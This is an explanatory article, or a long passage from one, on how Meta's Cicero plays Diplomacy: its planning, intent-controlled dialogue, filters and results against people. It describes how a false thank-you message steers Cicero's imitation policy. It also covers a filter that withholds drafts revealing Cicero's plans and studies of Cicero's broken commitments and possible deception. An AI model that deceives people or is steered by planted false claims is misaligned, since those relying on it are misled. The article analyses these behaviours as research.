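Diplodocus had a similar split because, as Bakhtin and colleagues put it, the best policy among potential partners is closer to a best response to them than to a copy of them. In Cicero, a higher λ for the others also gives weight to what they have said they will do. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same split to Hanabi. It uses a range of λ values to model people of different skill, then trains a partner to respond well to them without straying far from human play.

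Suppose France has promised not to attack Italy, and the anchor policy, with that promise in its input, gives an attack a 5% chance. The table shows how the range affects the chance of an attack that piKL predicts if attacking would raise France's expected score by 0.01 or by 0.05, with the other players' actions held fixed.

| λ for France (rounded) | Attack gains 0.01 | Attack gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
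| 0.001 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.003 | 56% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 13% | 90% |
| 0.031 | 7% | 21% |
| 0.096 | 6% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 6% |
| Average of the six | 31% | 54% |

If Cicero modelled France with λ = 0.003, the value it uses for itself, it would treat an attack worth 0.05 as a certainty, whatever France had promised. It would hardly ever rely on an ally who could gain from a stab, and nearly every ally in Diplomacy can. At λ = 0.3, it would predict that France would keep almost any promise. With the whole range, a promise still counts, but less so as the temptation grows. Brown and colleagues say they chose a wide range so that Cicero would favour actions that hold up whether or not players do what their messages imply.

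Cicero has no other defence against lies in the messages it receives. It predicts orders without classifying messages as honest or deceptive, so a lie matters only if it changes the prediction. The anchor policy may pick up some signs of betrayal by itself, since it learned from games in which people's orders did not always match their messages.

The designers also rescaled the six λ values for each position. They simulated the rest of the turn 100 times and measured how widely a player's estimated score varied. The λ values stayed about the same if the standard deviation was 0.05, which is typical at the start of a game, and roughly doubled if it was 0.10. The designers did this because they had informally noticed that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in value when the outcome is more uncertain. They also multiplied all the λ values by ten on the first turn to vary the openings,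 as in Diplodocus.

### A false thank-you

Letting the anchor policy choose Cicero's orders without planning would be dangerous, because the policy takes the conversation into account and a false message can change its choice. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the agent is England. The natural next step after its opening is to convoy an army to Norway, which means carrying it across the sea with a fleet. The imitation policy gives this a probability of about 94%. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, and sends the message "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England has not agreed to this, but the same policy now gives a convoy to Belgium a probability of 85%.

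According to the designers, people rarely send such a message unless there has been an agreement. In the training data, thanks and compliance go together because the agreement causes both. An imitation policy learns only that compliance tends to follow thanks, so anyone who works this out can steer it by thanking it for things it never promised. Meta AI's announcement of the system, *CICERO* (2022), gives a similar case in which a player thanks the agent for agreeing to leave Paris, and the agent might then leave even though this is a clear blunder.

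Planning corrects the mistake because the value function doesn't take messages as input. Russia's thanks can change what Cicero expects people to do, but not the value of a position with an English army in Norway. Suppose that after the message, the probabilities are 85% for Belgium and 15% for Norway. The odds in favour of Belgium are then 5.7 to 1, and the final rule gives Belgium an advantage of 0.003 × log 5.7, or about 0.005. If Norway is better for England by more than about half a percentage point of the final score, Cicero still goes to Norway.

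It is slightly too strong to say, as Brown and colleagues do, that planning "eliminates this weakness". False thanks can still decide Cicero's choice between two actions of nearly equal value, though Cicero then loses little. A wrong estimate from the value function is a more serious risk, because planning then gives no grounds for rejecting the action that the message suggests.

### Three replies from England

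An agent that ignored all messages would easily resist manipulation, so Bakhtin and colleagues use another position to show that Cicero also responds to honest messages. Cicero plays France, which is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. It has just proposed that they stop fighting so that England can attack Russia and France can attack Italy. The researchers tried three different replies from England, with the same board each time.

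In the first, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France pulls its fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% probability that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

In the second case, England says that France has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted. Cicero now puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

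In the third reply, England tries to trap Cicero, which is playing France, by offering to leave the Channel if France moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium. Cicero rejects these moves because they would leave it too exposed. It still pulls its fleet back, but its armies stay to defend the coast.

An imitation policy could have handled the first two replies, since people usually disengage after a friendly answer and fight on after a hostile one. The third also requires the value function, because England's tone is as friendly as in the first reply, and only the position France would be in after accepting shows that the offer is bad for France. The designers picked this case to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often Cicero judged such offers correctly in real games.

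### What a position is worth when players can talk

Cicero's planning depends heavily on its value function, and human games alone are not enough to train a good one. The webDiplomacy archive holds only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is a very noisy measure of the value of a position midway through it. Self-play can produce far more games, but simulating all their conversations would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

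The designers found a way round this. When people coordinate in private, their orders show it, even to someone who never sees the messages. An imitation policy that predicts all seven players' orders jointly will therefore learn which orders tend to go together, and can serve as the anchor for self-play without any dialogue. They called the resulting method CoShar piKL, short for "correlated and shared". It gives a combination of actions *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*₇) the probability

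π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp( Σ *Qᵢ*(*aᵢ*)/λ ),

where τ(*a*) is the probability of the whole combination under the joint human policy, and *Qᵢ*(*aᵢ*) is the expected score of player *i*'s own action. In ordinary piKL, each player has a separate anchor.

In the Ruhr and Munich example, if all four combinations are worth the same to everybody, separate anchors give each combination a probability of 25%, so French moves and German supports match only half the time. The joint anchor keeps the human pattern, in which they match 90% of the time. The simulated players behave as though they had talked, and the value function learns what positions are worth among players who can coordinate this way.

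The full calculation is too large to run, since 35 actions for each of seven players make about 64 billion combinations, so the designers used an approximation they called Correlated Best Response. On each turn of a self-play game, the program estimates how well each player's actions do on average and samples combinations from separate piKL policies. It then reweights the combinations to restore the correlations, much as Cicero does during a game. Training moves the policy network a small step toward the result, and the value network toward the expected scores. The joint anchor stays fixed throughout, with λ = 0.03.

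Brown and colleagues tested whether this helped by giving the same agent four different value functions. They ran each version against six imitation agents whose orders came from one joint policy, so they coordinated as people do, and among search-based agents that each acted independently. The standard errors are about one percentage point.

| How the value function was trained | Score against six coordinating agents | Score among independent agents |
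|---|---|---|
| Games played out by separate imitation policies | 45% | 17% |
| Games played out by a joint imitation policy | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with separate anchors, as in Diplodocus | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play with a joint anchor (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

Against opponents that coordinate, self-play with separate anchors barely improved on imitation, while the joint anchor added eight points. Among agents that don't coordinate, the joint anchor did worse than separate ones, as would be expected if the value function's learned estimates assume cooperation that doesn't happen. This reversal is the best evidence that the method captured coordination and didn't just produce a generally better value function.

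A test of the policies themselves supports the same conclusion. The separate and joint imitation policies each scored 13% when they controlled one power among six coordinating agents. When they controlled six powers against a single search-based agent, the separate policy scored a combined 47% and the joint policy 52%. The two policies are equally strong in a single seat, so the extra five points must come from coordination. Cicero's self-play policy scored 20% in the first test and 54% in the second.

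The designers used only programs as opponents in these tests because they couldn't practically run enough games against people. The coordinating agents drew their orders from the same kind of joint imitation policy that anchored Cicero's training. Their 55% therefore measures how well the value function suits a model of human coordination, and people may coordinate differently.

The value function is also the only part of the planner that accounts for what happens after the current turn. Like the one in Diplodocus, it can learn from the board and the recent orders that attacks tend to bring retaliation. But it can't distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that didn't. If the board and the orders are the same, the position has the same estimated value whether France attacks Italy after weeks of open hostility or an hour after swearing friendship. Cicero can therefore anticipate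 some of the consequences of a stab, but only those that players' orders reveal.

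## How planned moves control the messages

After Cicero plans its moves, it has to write messages that fit them. A language model trained only to imitate Diplomacy players would write what a person might say in the same position, whether or not it suited Cicero's plan. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained their language model to take planned moves as an extra input, which they call an intent.

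### What an intent is

A message's intent is the set of actions its sender and recipient would most probably take, on the current turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more after that message. In practice it extends to the next turn in which units move, so the intent of a spring message covers the spring and fall orders.

Suppose again that Italy writes to France, "I'll support you into Munich." The intent is that France's army in Burgundy attacks Munich and Italy's army in Tyrolia supports it. Because an intent is defined by what the players will do, even a message that mentions no moves has one. The intent of "How are you today?" is whatever orders the two players were already likely to give. Such messages are common. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked up 8,878 utterances from human games, and 4,412 of them expressed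 no intended move.

The designers considered letting the planner control more of each message, such as its tone, which of the moves it focused on, or what it said about other players' moves. They decided against it because richer intents would be harder to label in the training data and harder for the planner to choose. The planner compares moves by their expected score and cannot calculate the value of a friendly tone. Richer intents would also be more likely to give the language model combinations unlike those in its training data, and it tends to write badly in such cases.

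Using planned moves to control the messages also helped because the language model no longer had to learn which moves were legal or wise. MetaAI_Official explained on Reddit that the model could suggest good moves to people because the planner had already found them and put them in the intent.

The choice left a good deal of negotiation outside the planner's control. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from 4,000 human games, including discussing moves, giving reasons, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These two also had the largest coefficients (0.54 and 0.51) in a regression that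 allowed for how much each player wrote. This doesn't prove that rapport wins centres, because players who are doing well may have more people to be friendly with. If it does, Cicero's planner controlled only one of the two tactics that matter most, and its rapport-building came from imitation.

### Labelling the messages

The designers had nearly 13 million human messages to train on, but no record of what the players were planning when they wrote them. The designers therefore had to infer an intent for every message.

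The orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn are an unreliable label for a message, because a player may have been lying or may have changed plans after a later message. Suppose Italy promises to support France into Munich but instead sends the army to Piedmont, on the French border. With the actual orders as the label, the language model would learn to write "I'll support you into Munich" when planning to move to Piedmont. After enough examples like this, the intent would no longer control what the message promised.

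So the designers trained a separate model, the intent model, to predict orders from the conversation, and used its predictions as labels. To keep lies from distorting these predictions, they removed the turns in which someone had most likely lied. They had no list of lies, but they did have an early dialogue model, and they used it to estimate how likely one player would be to open the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn":

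lie score = max over pairs (*i*, *j*) of Σ P( *i* sends *m* to *j* | this turn's messages, and the state of the game after the orders )

The sum runs over a list of such accusations *m*. The designers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the intent model's training data only. The dialogue model still learned from the messages in those turns, but with labels that reflected what the messages promised. Italy's false promise would ideally get the label "Tyrolia supports Burgundy to Munich", because an honest player who wrote it would have given that order.

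Because players could change their plans later, the designers cut off the conversation at the message they were labelling. They then added an invented message from each player to the other, saying "I've entered those orders." These messages led the intent model to predict the orders the two would give if they had agreed. Otherwise, it might have predicted that the other player would refuse a proposal, which would have made the proposal hard to label. When the model predicted the recipient's orders, the designers also hid the recipient's conversations with everyone else from it.

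The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages after marking by hand which orders each one referred to. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" refers to an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. The table shows how often the predicted orders included the marked ones. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Intent model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
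| Starts from a model trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Adds the invented agreement | 93% |
| Leaves out the 5% of turns most likely to involve lies | 97% |

The last step changed the result for only about eight of the 194 messages, so the benefit of leaving out the lies is less certain than the benefit of the whole procedure. The test also provides little evidence about small talk, because it used messages that referred to particular orders.

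### Training the dialogue model

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters. The designers started with R2C2, a model already trained on internet text, and trained it further on the labelled messages. To predict a message, the dialogue model takes in the sender's conversations with all six other players, the board, the recent orders, the game's settings, the time since the last message, a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5, and the intent. When Cicero played, the designers always set the rating to 5, which represents roughly the top fifth of players.

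Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of this training in which Turkey's intent is to move a fleet from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea with support from an Austrian fleet in Greece. In the message the model must predict, Turkey asks Austria for that support and adds that it can't have Italy in the Aegean. The request comes directly from the intent, but the model has to learn to supply the reason from the board and the conversation.

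Messages in the archive vary a lot in quality, and the model tends to continue in the style of the conversation so far. A game starts with no conversation to continue, so the designers inserted two messages written by expert players, as if Cicero had already sent them to other powers. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, people preferred the ones produced this way 73% of the time.

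Another model decides whether Cicero should write to a given player. It doesn't take the intent as input, so it could miss a plan that needed discussing. The designers added two rules to make up for this. In the first two game years, Cicero tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn. After that, it starts a conversation with another player whenever its initial plan has the two of them helping each other or attacking the same opponent. This happened with at least one player on 65.5% of the later turns.

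### Choosing which moves to discuss

During play, Cicero's own part of the intent is the action it currently plans to take. The recipient's part is harder to choose, because it must be a move that would help Cicero and that the recipient might make.

Cicero considers only moves that the recipient is reasonably likely to play, according to the planner, and that people are reasonably likely to discuss at this point in the conversation, according to a second model trained on the labelled messages. In each case, "reasonably likely" means at least a tenth as probable as the most probable move. From the moves that qualify, Cicero picks the one with the highest expected score for itself, assuming that it plays its own planned action. If none qualifies, it uses the move that people would be most likely to discuss.

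Suppose Cicero is Italy, plans to support an attack on Munich, and is about to write to France. The table gives some invented numbers.

| French move | Chance France plays it | Chance people discuss it | Italy's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Munich and guard Marseilles | 50% | 60% | 0.21 |
| Stay in Burgundy | 40% | 30% | 0.18 |
| Attack Munich and leave Marseilles empty | 4% | 2% | 0.24 |

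Italy would gain most if France left Marseilles empty, but this move doesn't qualify because 4% is less than a tenth of 50%, and 2% is less than a tenth of 60%. Cicero instead proposes that France attack Munich and guard Marseilles.

The planner rates a move as more likely if it is good for the player receiving the message. Cicero's suggestions will therefore often help that player, even though Cicero chooses among them by its own expected score.

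The intent also includes orders for later turns, but Cicero doesn't plan these. To save time, the designers had the second model predict the orders people would be likely to have in mind, given the moves already chosen for the current turn. So when Cicero suggests what it and an ally could do next, the suggestion is a guess at what people in their position would propose, and no calculation has shown that it is good for either of them.

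### Three plans for England

Bakhtin and colleagues use a position in which Cicero plays England to show how intents affect its messages. They gave the dialogue model three different plans and had it write to France, Germany and Russia for each plan.

| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway in a way that is friendly to Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
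| Convoy an army to Norway and move to the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks if Russia minds an army in Norway |
| Convoy an army to Norway and support France into Belgium, keeping Germany out | Offers support into Belgium | Asks if Germany will block Russia | Asks if Russia minds an army in Norway |

England's requests and offers change with the plan, especially in the messages to France. But the model still determines how much of the plan the messages mention. Under the second plan, England tells Germany about the move to the Barents Sea but not Russia, the target. Russia gets the same message under the third plan, which has no such move. Under the first plan, England asks France for help while telling Germany that France will fall. The plan's description doesn't call for this, though Diplomacy players write this sort of thing.

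### What the experts thought of the messages

To measure the effect more generally, two expert players on the team rated unfiltered messages for 126 positions from human games, which they had picked for being interesting. They didn't know which of three models had written each message. "High quality" meant notably better than an average person's message.

| The model's input | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
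|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent (Cicero) | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Adding the intent cut the number of messages that didn't fit the plan from 21 to 9, its clearest benefit. It also improved the fit with the board in four more cases and the quality in ten more, but with 126 positions either difference could be due to chance. Messages from the models without intents fit the plan fairly well even though those models had never received it, probably because a vague message seldom contradicts anything.

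The intent also made the model better at predicting real messages. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, fell from 7.94 to 7.70, a bigger drop than adding the board state had produced. This confirms that the model uses the intent, but it doesn't show a deeper grasp of what players want, because the intent model generated each label from the message itself, so the label already contained some information about the content.

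### Filtering out bad messages

Even with intents, 13% of the messages in this test didn't fit the board and 7% didn't fit the plan. Cicero sent about 130 messages a game, and a few absurd ones could make it lose an ally. It therefore runs each draft through a series of filters.

Sixteen classifiers check messages for nonsense. The designers trained them to tell real human messages from corrupted ones. To corrupt messages, they swapped place names, so that "Move to Paris" became "Move to Picardy", or deleted earlier messages, so that a reply no longer followed from anything. They also blanked out half the words in a message and had a weak model fill the gaps without information about the board, which produced fluent text with wrong details. Some classifiers specialised in numbers, negations, or the reasons that follow a word like "because", all of which the dialogue model often got wrong.

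Cicero drops a draft if any one of its sixteen classifiers rates it likely enough to be nonsense. On 362 messages labelled by experts, this caught 83% of the nonsense. The filter also rejects many sensible messages. On the 1,448 messages used to tune it, it caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, which implies that it rejected more than half of the sensible ones. In real games it rejected 53% of drafts. Rejecting a sensible draft does no harm beyond the time taken to write another, unless the filter favours certain kinds of message. A bland "ok" is rarely wrong, so the designers checked that the filter didn't leave mostly bland messages. Among messages of at least 30 characters, it reduced the median length by only 1.7%.

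A separate filter checks that a draft fits its intent. It calculates how probable Cicero's planned action is, given the conversation with and without the draft, and rejects the draft if it lowers that probability by more than a small threshold. In a test on 1,013 messages, experts had found 20 that contradicted their intents. The filter caught 13 of these but also rejected about 240 messages that were fine. The catch rate is only a rough estimate because there were so few contradictions. The filter checks only Cicero's own action for the current turn, not what the draft says about the recipient's moves or later turns.

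A draft can also be sensible and accurate but unwise, for example if it tells Germany about the coming attack on Munich. To catch such leaks, Cicero writes eight drafts and predicts how the recipient would play after reading each one. It calculates the expected score of its planned action against each prediction. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.007 of the total score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and picks at random from the rest. The designers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.

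Cicero's developers could have had it send the draft with the highest expected score, but they wanted to prevent blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. In a test on 127 situations, experts who had a preference chose the message Cicero accepted over the one it rejected 62% of the time. That is better than chance, but they still preferred the rejected message 38% of the time.

The last two filters pull in different directions. Suppose Cicero, as Italy, is about to help France take Munich and is writing to Germany. A warning about the attack fits the plan but would lower Cicero's expected score. A promise to defend Munich might raise the expected score but contradicts the plan. If both filters work, Cicero will write about something else, such as Russia. (Whether this made Cicero honest is a separate question.)

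Some simpler rules block repeated messages, several very short messages in a row, offensive language, and about 100 words and phrases on subjects Cicero had no information about, such as "timezone" and "previous game".

Some mistakes still got through, as in a game against one of the researchers. Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice, but later wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy replied, "You suggested I move to Venice!" Checking a message against the current plan can't catch this kind of contradiction if the plan has changed since the earlier message. The nonsense classifiers might have caught it, but they also missed it.

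### What the planner can't ask for

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave Cicero little control over asking questions, explaining its actions or revealing information strategically. Cicero still did all three, and the England example shows it asking a question. It learned to do so from the human messages in its training data, without direction from the planner.

A person playing Italy might ask France about its fleet because the best place for Italy's own fleet depends on the answer. Cicero's planner can use the answer if it gets one, but it can't calculate that the question is worth asking. An intent contains only orders, so it can't include the goal of finding out what France is doing.

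Cicero's dialogue model never receives the expected scores behind the planner's choice of move. When Cicero explains a move, it gives a reason that a person might have given, which may have nothing to do with why the planner chose the move. The same is true of its reassurances and compliments.

The planner has slightly more control over what Cicero reveals, because the value filter can reject a draft that gives away too much. But the filter can only choose among the drafts it gets, so Cicero can't decide to tell Austria about a Russian plan now to gain Austria's trust two turns later.

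### Reading the plan behind a message

The intent also provides a record of what Cicero was planning when it wrote each message. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged these intents in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. No such record exists for human players, so the researchers asked them to enter their planned moves before each turn's negotiations began. They could then compare a player's first plan with the suggestions that player received and the player's final orders. If a player took up a suggestion that wasn't in the first plan, the researchers counted it as persuasion.

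Outsiders can do this because Meta released Cicero's code and trained models. ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, an archived copy of the code, also includes records of Cicero's games, but only the conversations with players who agreed to publication. It does not include the human games used for training.

If Cicero promises to support France and then doesn't, it may have planned the support when it wrote the message and changed its plan afterwards, or the message may have contradicted its plan from the start. The two cases look the same to the other players, but an observer can tell them apart by checking Cicero's intents when it wrote the message.

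The record is less useful for promises that don't involve a particular move. In one of Wongkamjan and colleagues' examples, a human playing Italy deceitfully accepts Turkey's offer of an alliance. The researchers' automatic check for broken promises misses this because it compares moves, and the message contains none. If Cicero were the one accepting, its intents wouldn't solve the problem. They would show its planned orders for the current turn and a guess at the next turn's, but not whether it meant to stay loyal after that, because Cicero makes no such plan.

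## Cicero's results against people and what its dialogue added

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a "blitz" league on the website webDiplomacy, where each round of negotiation lasts five minutes and a game takes less than two hours. Its opponents were 82 people, who filled the other 240 seats. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero scored 25.8% on average and its opponents scored 12.4%.

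These two figures depend on each other, because the shares in each game add up to 100%. A better comparison is with the average share per seat, 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

### Where Cicero ranked

Cicero ranked 10th of the 83 participants by average score. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game. The other three had played two, four and eleven games, and the one who played eleven averaged 35.1%. Cicero therefore ranked fourth among the 46 participants who played more than once, which is the basis for the "top 10%" figure, and second among the 19 who played at least five games.

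In Meta's earlier no-press tournament, each program played 50 games, and the standard errors of their average scores were 3 to 4 percentage points. If scores in the league varied about as much, Cicero's average is uncertain by about four points. Cicero was clearly better than the average participant, but there were too few games to tell whether it was better or worse than the best regular player.

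Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. This is weaker evidence because only six of the 21 participants played five or more games, and the ranking used each player's best three, which helps those who play more often.

How much Cicero's results show also depends on the strength of its opponents. MetaAI_Official described them on Reddit as a mix of new players and experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. A self-described weak player, who had finished ahead of Cicero twice and behind it once, replied there that skill varied widely and that nobody in the league ranked at the top of the game. The player later added that some of the people who had helped design and test the format were good. "Human-level" therefore means strong by the standards of a mixed online league, which didn't test Cicero against a field of champions.

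### What the format favoured

Five-minute turns gave people very little time to hold six conversations, form a plan and enter orders, but Cicero could write to everyone at once. Bakhtin and colleagues think Cicero's errors and contradictions aroused little suspicion, probably because the short turns kept people in a hurry and because people sometimes make similar mistakes themselves.

The team had aimed for games with 24-hour turns. According to MetaAI_Official, they switched to a faster format because one such game can take months, which would have left them with too few games. People send about as many messages in the slow format, but the messages are much longer, and players have time to question a strange remark. The team expected that Cicero could make more mistakes while explaining the first. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on Cicero, thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes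 would be the most intense test, because players would write complex messages and still expect quick replies.

The league also hid usernames during play, so someone who noticed an odd habit in one game couldn't look out for the same player in the next, and Cicero carried no reputation between games. Players also didn't know that a particular game included an AI. In the team's earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. In the league, no message sent during a game suggested that anyone had noticed the AI, though one person voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts after a game.

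### Did talking change the moves?

A player can score well through good moves, good talk or both, and the league score doesn't separate them. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore compared the orders Cicero actually played in the league games with those it had planned at the start of each turn, before anyone had written anything, and with those Diplodocus-High, the no-press agent, would have played in the same positions. They also counted the orders of the people in those games.

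The last column of the table counts supports for another player's move, given or received, where the supported unit made that move. All figures are averages per game.

| Orders | Supports for other players | Effective supports | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero's plans before any talk that turn | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
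| People | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Talking during the turn increased Cicero's coordinated moves by about half a move per game, or a quarter. The people it beat still made almost one more coordinated move per game than it did.

The half-move leaves out part of the effect of dialogue. Cicero's plans at the start of a turn already took account of messages from earlier turns. The comparison also keeps the other players' orders fixed, so it doesn't measure whether Cicero changed anyone else's mind. But it may make Cicero's final orders look better than they were, because the other players had made their arrangements with the real Cicero, and different orders would fit those arrangements less well. This probably hurts Diplodocus most, since it ignores messages.

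### Silencing Cicero in simulation

Entering a silent Cicero in the league would directly test what its dialogue added. MetaAI_Official said the team never tried one with people, who would probably have found it frustrating, refused to cooperate with it and quickly recognised it as an AI.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested altered versions of Cicero against other programs. In each test, one agent played 280 games against six copies of another, 40 as each country. The imitation agents in the table imitated how highly rated people talk and move, but did not plan. The margins of error are less than two percentage points.

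| One copy of | Among six imitation agents | Among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, sending none and ignoring all it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
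| The same, without intents or filters | 52.0% | not tested |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In games with imitation agents, Cicero scored 18 points lower when it sent no messages, but the quality of its messages hardly mattered. Without intents, its messages no longer followed its plans, yet its score didn't fall. Removing the filters that blocked nonsense didn't lower the score either. Sending more messages raised the score, and removing the filters let more messages through.

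Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the human games the imitation agents learned from. Players who exchange many friendly messages in those games usually treat each other well, so the agents behave kindly toward anyone who writes to them a lot. The same confusion of cause and effect sent England's army to Belgium after a false thank-you. The researchers warn that tests against imitation agents may therefore be unreliable for judging changes to an agent's dialogue.

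The games among Ciceros are more informative, because a planner that weighs expected scores is harder to persuade with talk. Sending four times as many messages made no clear difference in these games. A Cicero that neither sent nor read messages lost about four points, while one with a worse value function lost six. So dialogue helped against these opponents, but judging positions well helped at least as much.

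In the league, Cicero used the talkative setting, which its designers switched off for the first row of the table to make the comparison with imitation agents fairer. If people also tend to trust those who write to them often, some of Cicero's success in the league may have come from the number of its messages, and the simulations can't rule this out.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven Ciceros, in which three could send messages and four were silent. The three used full natural language in 60 games, only messages about moves in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the last 60. Messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 supply centres more than random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The researchers conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance. However, the interval includes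 a gain of almost one centre, which is substantial when the average player has fewer than five. The games also tested only how Ciceros respond to each other, and people may respond to Cicero differently.

### Two dozen games with people who knew

For their main study, published in 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and players knew from the start that they would face a computer.

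Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good, and 20 is well above that. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and very small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). These averages come from few games; only five people played England, for example. The researchers say that Cicero "nearly always wins" and that this strongly suggests superhuman strategy, but the results show only that it outplayed this group of volunteers.

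**Recognising Cicero.** Players guessed throughout the game which of their opponents were AI. The researchers gave the guesses an F-score, which combines the share of Ciceros that players found with the share of their accusations that were right, and is at most 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, and people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know such agents exist.

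The final figure doesn't by itself show that players could tell people and Ciceros apart, because most of the opponents were Ciceros. In a game with three people and four Ciceros, a person who accused all six opponents would find every Cicero and be right two times in three, for an F-score of 0.8. The higher scores of returning players are better evidence that people learned to recognise Cicero. In a survey after the games, 29% of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" and 33% disagreed.

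**Persuasion and broken promises.** The researchers trained a program to turn each message into a structured record of the moves it mentioned, then compared those moves with the players' orders. They counted persuasion as successful if the recipient played a suggested move that wasn't in the recipient's first plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised or agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

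| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. People talking to other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero did. This is the most direct evidence that Cicero's dialogue was weaker than human players', but two features of the study may exaggerate the gap.

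Players knew they might be talking to a machine, and someone who distrusts machines may turn down good advice from one. The players were suspicious, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from people. The definition of persuasion also matters, because the study doesn't count suggestions that match what the recipient was already planning. Cicero suggests moves that its planner already considers fairly likely, so many of its successful suggestions may fall into this group, though they can still help two players coordinate.

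The broken-commitment rates are less reliable. When experts checked about 4,800 messages, the program had flagged 39, of which 20 were real cases, and it had missed eight more. With about half of its flags wrong, small differences between rates of around 1% mean little. The program also can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan. (Whether Cicero deceived people is a dispute of its own.)

The survey suggests that many people found Cicero a poor partner. In 52% of the 42 responses, players disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players. Only 17% agreed that the AIs communicated transparently, compared with 45% for people.

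Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and hasn't mastered communication, and USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) described the study to the public the same way. The claim about communication is better supported than the claim about strategy. Every Cicero that played with people had full use of language, so the games can't show how many they would have won without it. The researchers proposed a follow-up of five to ten games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves.

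Diplodocus-High, which used no dialogue, averaged 27% against people in the no-press tournament, about the same as Cicero's 25.8% in the league. The players and end dates differed, so the close scores may be partly luck. They don't mean that Cicero's dialogue added nothing, because its opponents could also talk and could have combined against a player who never answered. More likely, planning gave Cicero its advantage, and dialogue let it keep that advantage in a game where everyone else was negotiating.

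These measurements come from a 2022 system whose language model was small by later standards, so its persuasion rates are not an upper bound for newer models.

### What expert players and critics thought

The experts who had worked on Cicero were impressed by its conversation as well as its moves. *Human level full press Diplomacy some bare facts* quotes Goff praising its "ability to communicate with empathy and build rapport" in support of its strategy. He also said in the Reddit session that Cicero, like strong human players, doesn't let anger affect its decisions. Meta claimed that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. Survey responses from the later study suggest the opposite, although those players knew that AIs were in the game and the league's players didn't.

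Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) drew attention to a video in which CaptainMeme, a professional player, played against six copies of Cicero. He hardly mentioned that they were AIs and treated them as six very good players.

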